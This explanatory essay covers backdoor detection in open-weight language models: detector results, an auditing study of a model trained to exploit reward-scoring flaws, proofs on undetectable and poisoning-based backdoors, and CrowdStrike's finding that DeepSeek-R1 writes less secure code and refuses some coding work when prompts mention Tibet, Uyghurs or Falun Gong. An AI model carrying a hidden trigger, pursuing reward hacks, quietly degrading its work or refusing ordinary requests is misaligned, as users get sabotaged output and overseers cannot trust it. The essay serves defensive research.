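Bulut also gave an AI model a description of what the fine-tuning was for and a one-page summary of how it had changed the weights. Using only these, the AI model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and it correctly described the hidden change in all 40 cases. When the description said that the new web address was intended, it flagged only one of the 47. The same change can be an attack or something the customer asked for, so a detector can't distinguish the two from the weights alone.

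The method did much worse on other kinds of changes. It missed all 12 backdoors that altered a single character of the address and all 48 in LoRA adapters, small add-on files that many people use instead of changing the whole model. Comparing the outputs caught 41 of those 48. The method's false-alarm rate of 2.2% is low for this field, but it would produce roughly 72,000 false alarms across Hugging Face's 3.3 million public repositories.

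Other tools have had more basic problems with clean models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that an early version of its scanner flagged all five clean models in a first trial as suspicious. Five models are too few to establish an error rate, but the result shows how easily a scanner can mistake normal oddities for tampering.

According to TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting sabotaged AI, weight analysis works best on smaller models and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures" (quoted in Khilar). Most of the models in these tests had fewer than 1 billion weights, while the full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

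### Auditors with and without the weights

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well people could find a model's hidden aim. They had trained the model to seek out and exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

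This suggests that publishing weights makes a model easier to audit, but one team's failure is weak evidence. The other three teams could also search the training data, which most open-weight models don't come with, so access to the weights alone may not explain their success. The hidden aim also differed from a usual backdoor because it could affect the model's behaviour without a particular trigger.

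Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 45 of their 47 backdoors themselves, and Khilar and Bulut planted all of theirs, as is the practice in most of this research. Planting backdoors lets researchers count the ones their tools miss, which nobody can do for backdoors in real software. But the detection rates show how well the tools find the kinds of backdoor that researchers build, which are often triggered by a fixed phrase and have an obvious effect. An attacker as patient as Jia Tan would probably choose something less obvious, and might test it against the published scanners first.

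### What the undetectability theorem leaves open

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs can detect. For some simpler types of model, they proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that even someone with the weights and the training data could not detect the backdoor.

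The second result is more relevant to published weights, but it does not cover today's large language models. Later work, summarised by Khilar, has extended it to some image-recognition networks. The second result also assumes that the attacker controls the random choices made during training. If someone else made those choices and a checker repeated the training, the attacker could not plant the backdoor this way.

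An attacker who can only poison the training data is more limited. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if poisoned examples can teach a model to recognise a trigger, a defender can learn to recognise it too by repeating the attacker's training, with no more examples than the attacker used. If the attacker's model misses at most 5% of triggers and reacts wrongly to at most 1% of other inputs, the defender's copy will be wrong on at most 5% of inputs overall.

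A trigger too complicated for the defender to learn is therefore also too complicated for the attacker to teach the model. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the trigger depended on a simple secret, and both failed when it depended on a cryptographically hard one. So poisoned data alone probably can't produce a trigger as well protected as the one in xz, which only the holder of a private key could use.

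Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender has many inputs correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers. Getting these inputs is usually the hardest part, since a defender who has them already knows there is a backdoor. The proof also does not apply to an attacker who sets the weights directly, as anyone who uploads a model file could do.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

A well-documented example from a widely used model may not be a backdoor. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike repeated each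 prompt five times, which produced 30,250 answers.

Without any such description, 19% of the code was vulnerable. This rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure. In one follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur community, and the model left the administration page open to everyone. A website for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

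The Tibet figure is less certain than it looks. Each description was used for 250 answers, so if the answers are independent, the difference of 8.2 percentage points is about 2.2 standard errors. Among 121 descriptions, one or two increases of that size would be expected by chance. The grading adds uncertainty because it was done by another AI model, which agreed with a human about whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 checked answers. Still, the result is more convincing because several of the descriptions that made the code worse concerned subjects the Chinese government censors.

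This looks like a sleeper agent because the model writes less secure code when certain words appear in the prompt. But CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do this. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training the model to avoid certain subjects might have taught it to associate them with something bad. That association could then have affected the code it writes. Researchers have seen such side effects in other models and call them emergent misalignment.

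The political training was probably deliberate. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after planning a complete answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the published weights without an outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the model itself. That makes it plausible that the insecure code was a by-product of the political training, but doesn't prove it. A saboteur who wanted deniability might also choose to raise the rate of ordinary mistakes by a few percentage points.

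Investigators can look up who made a suspicious change to open-source code, when they made it, and what reason they gave. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 but not its training data. Outsiders can measure how often the model writes insecure code for a customer in Tibet, but they can't look up which training examples caused it or why someone included them.
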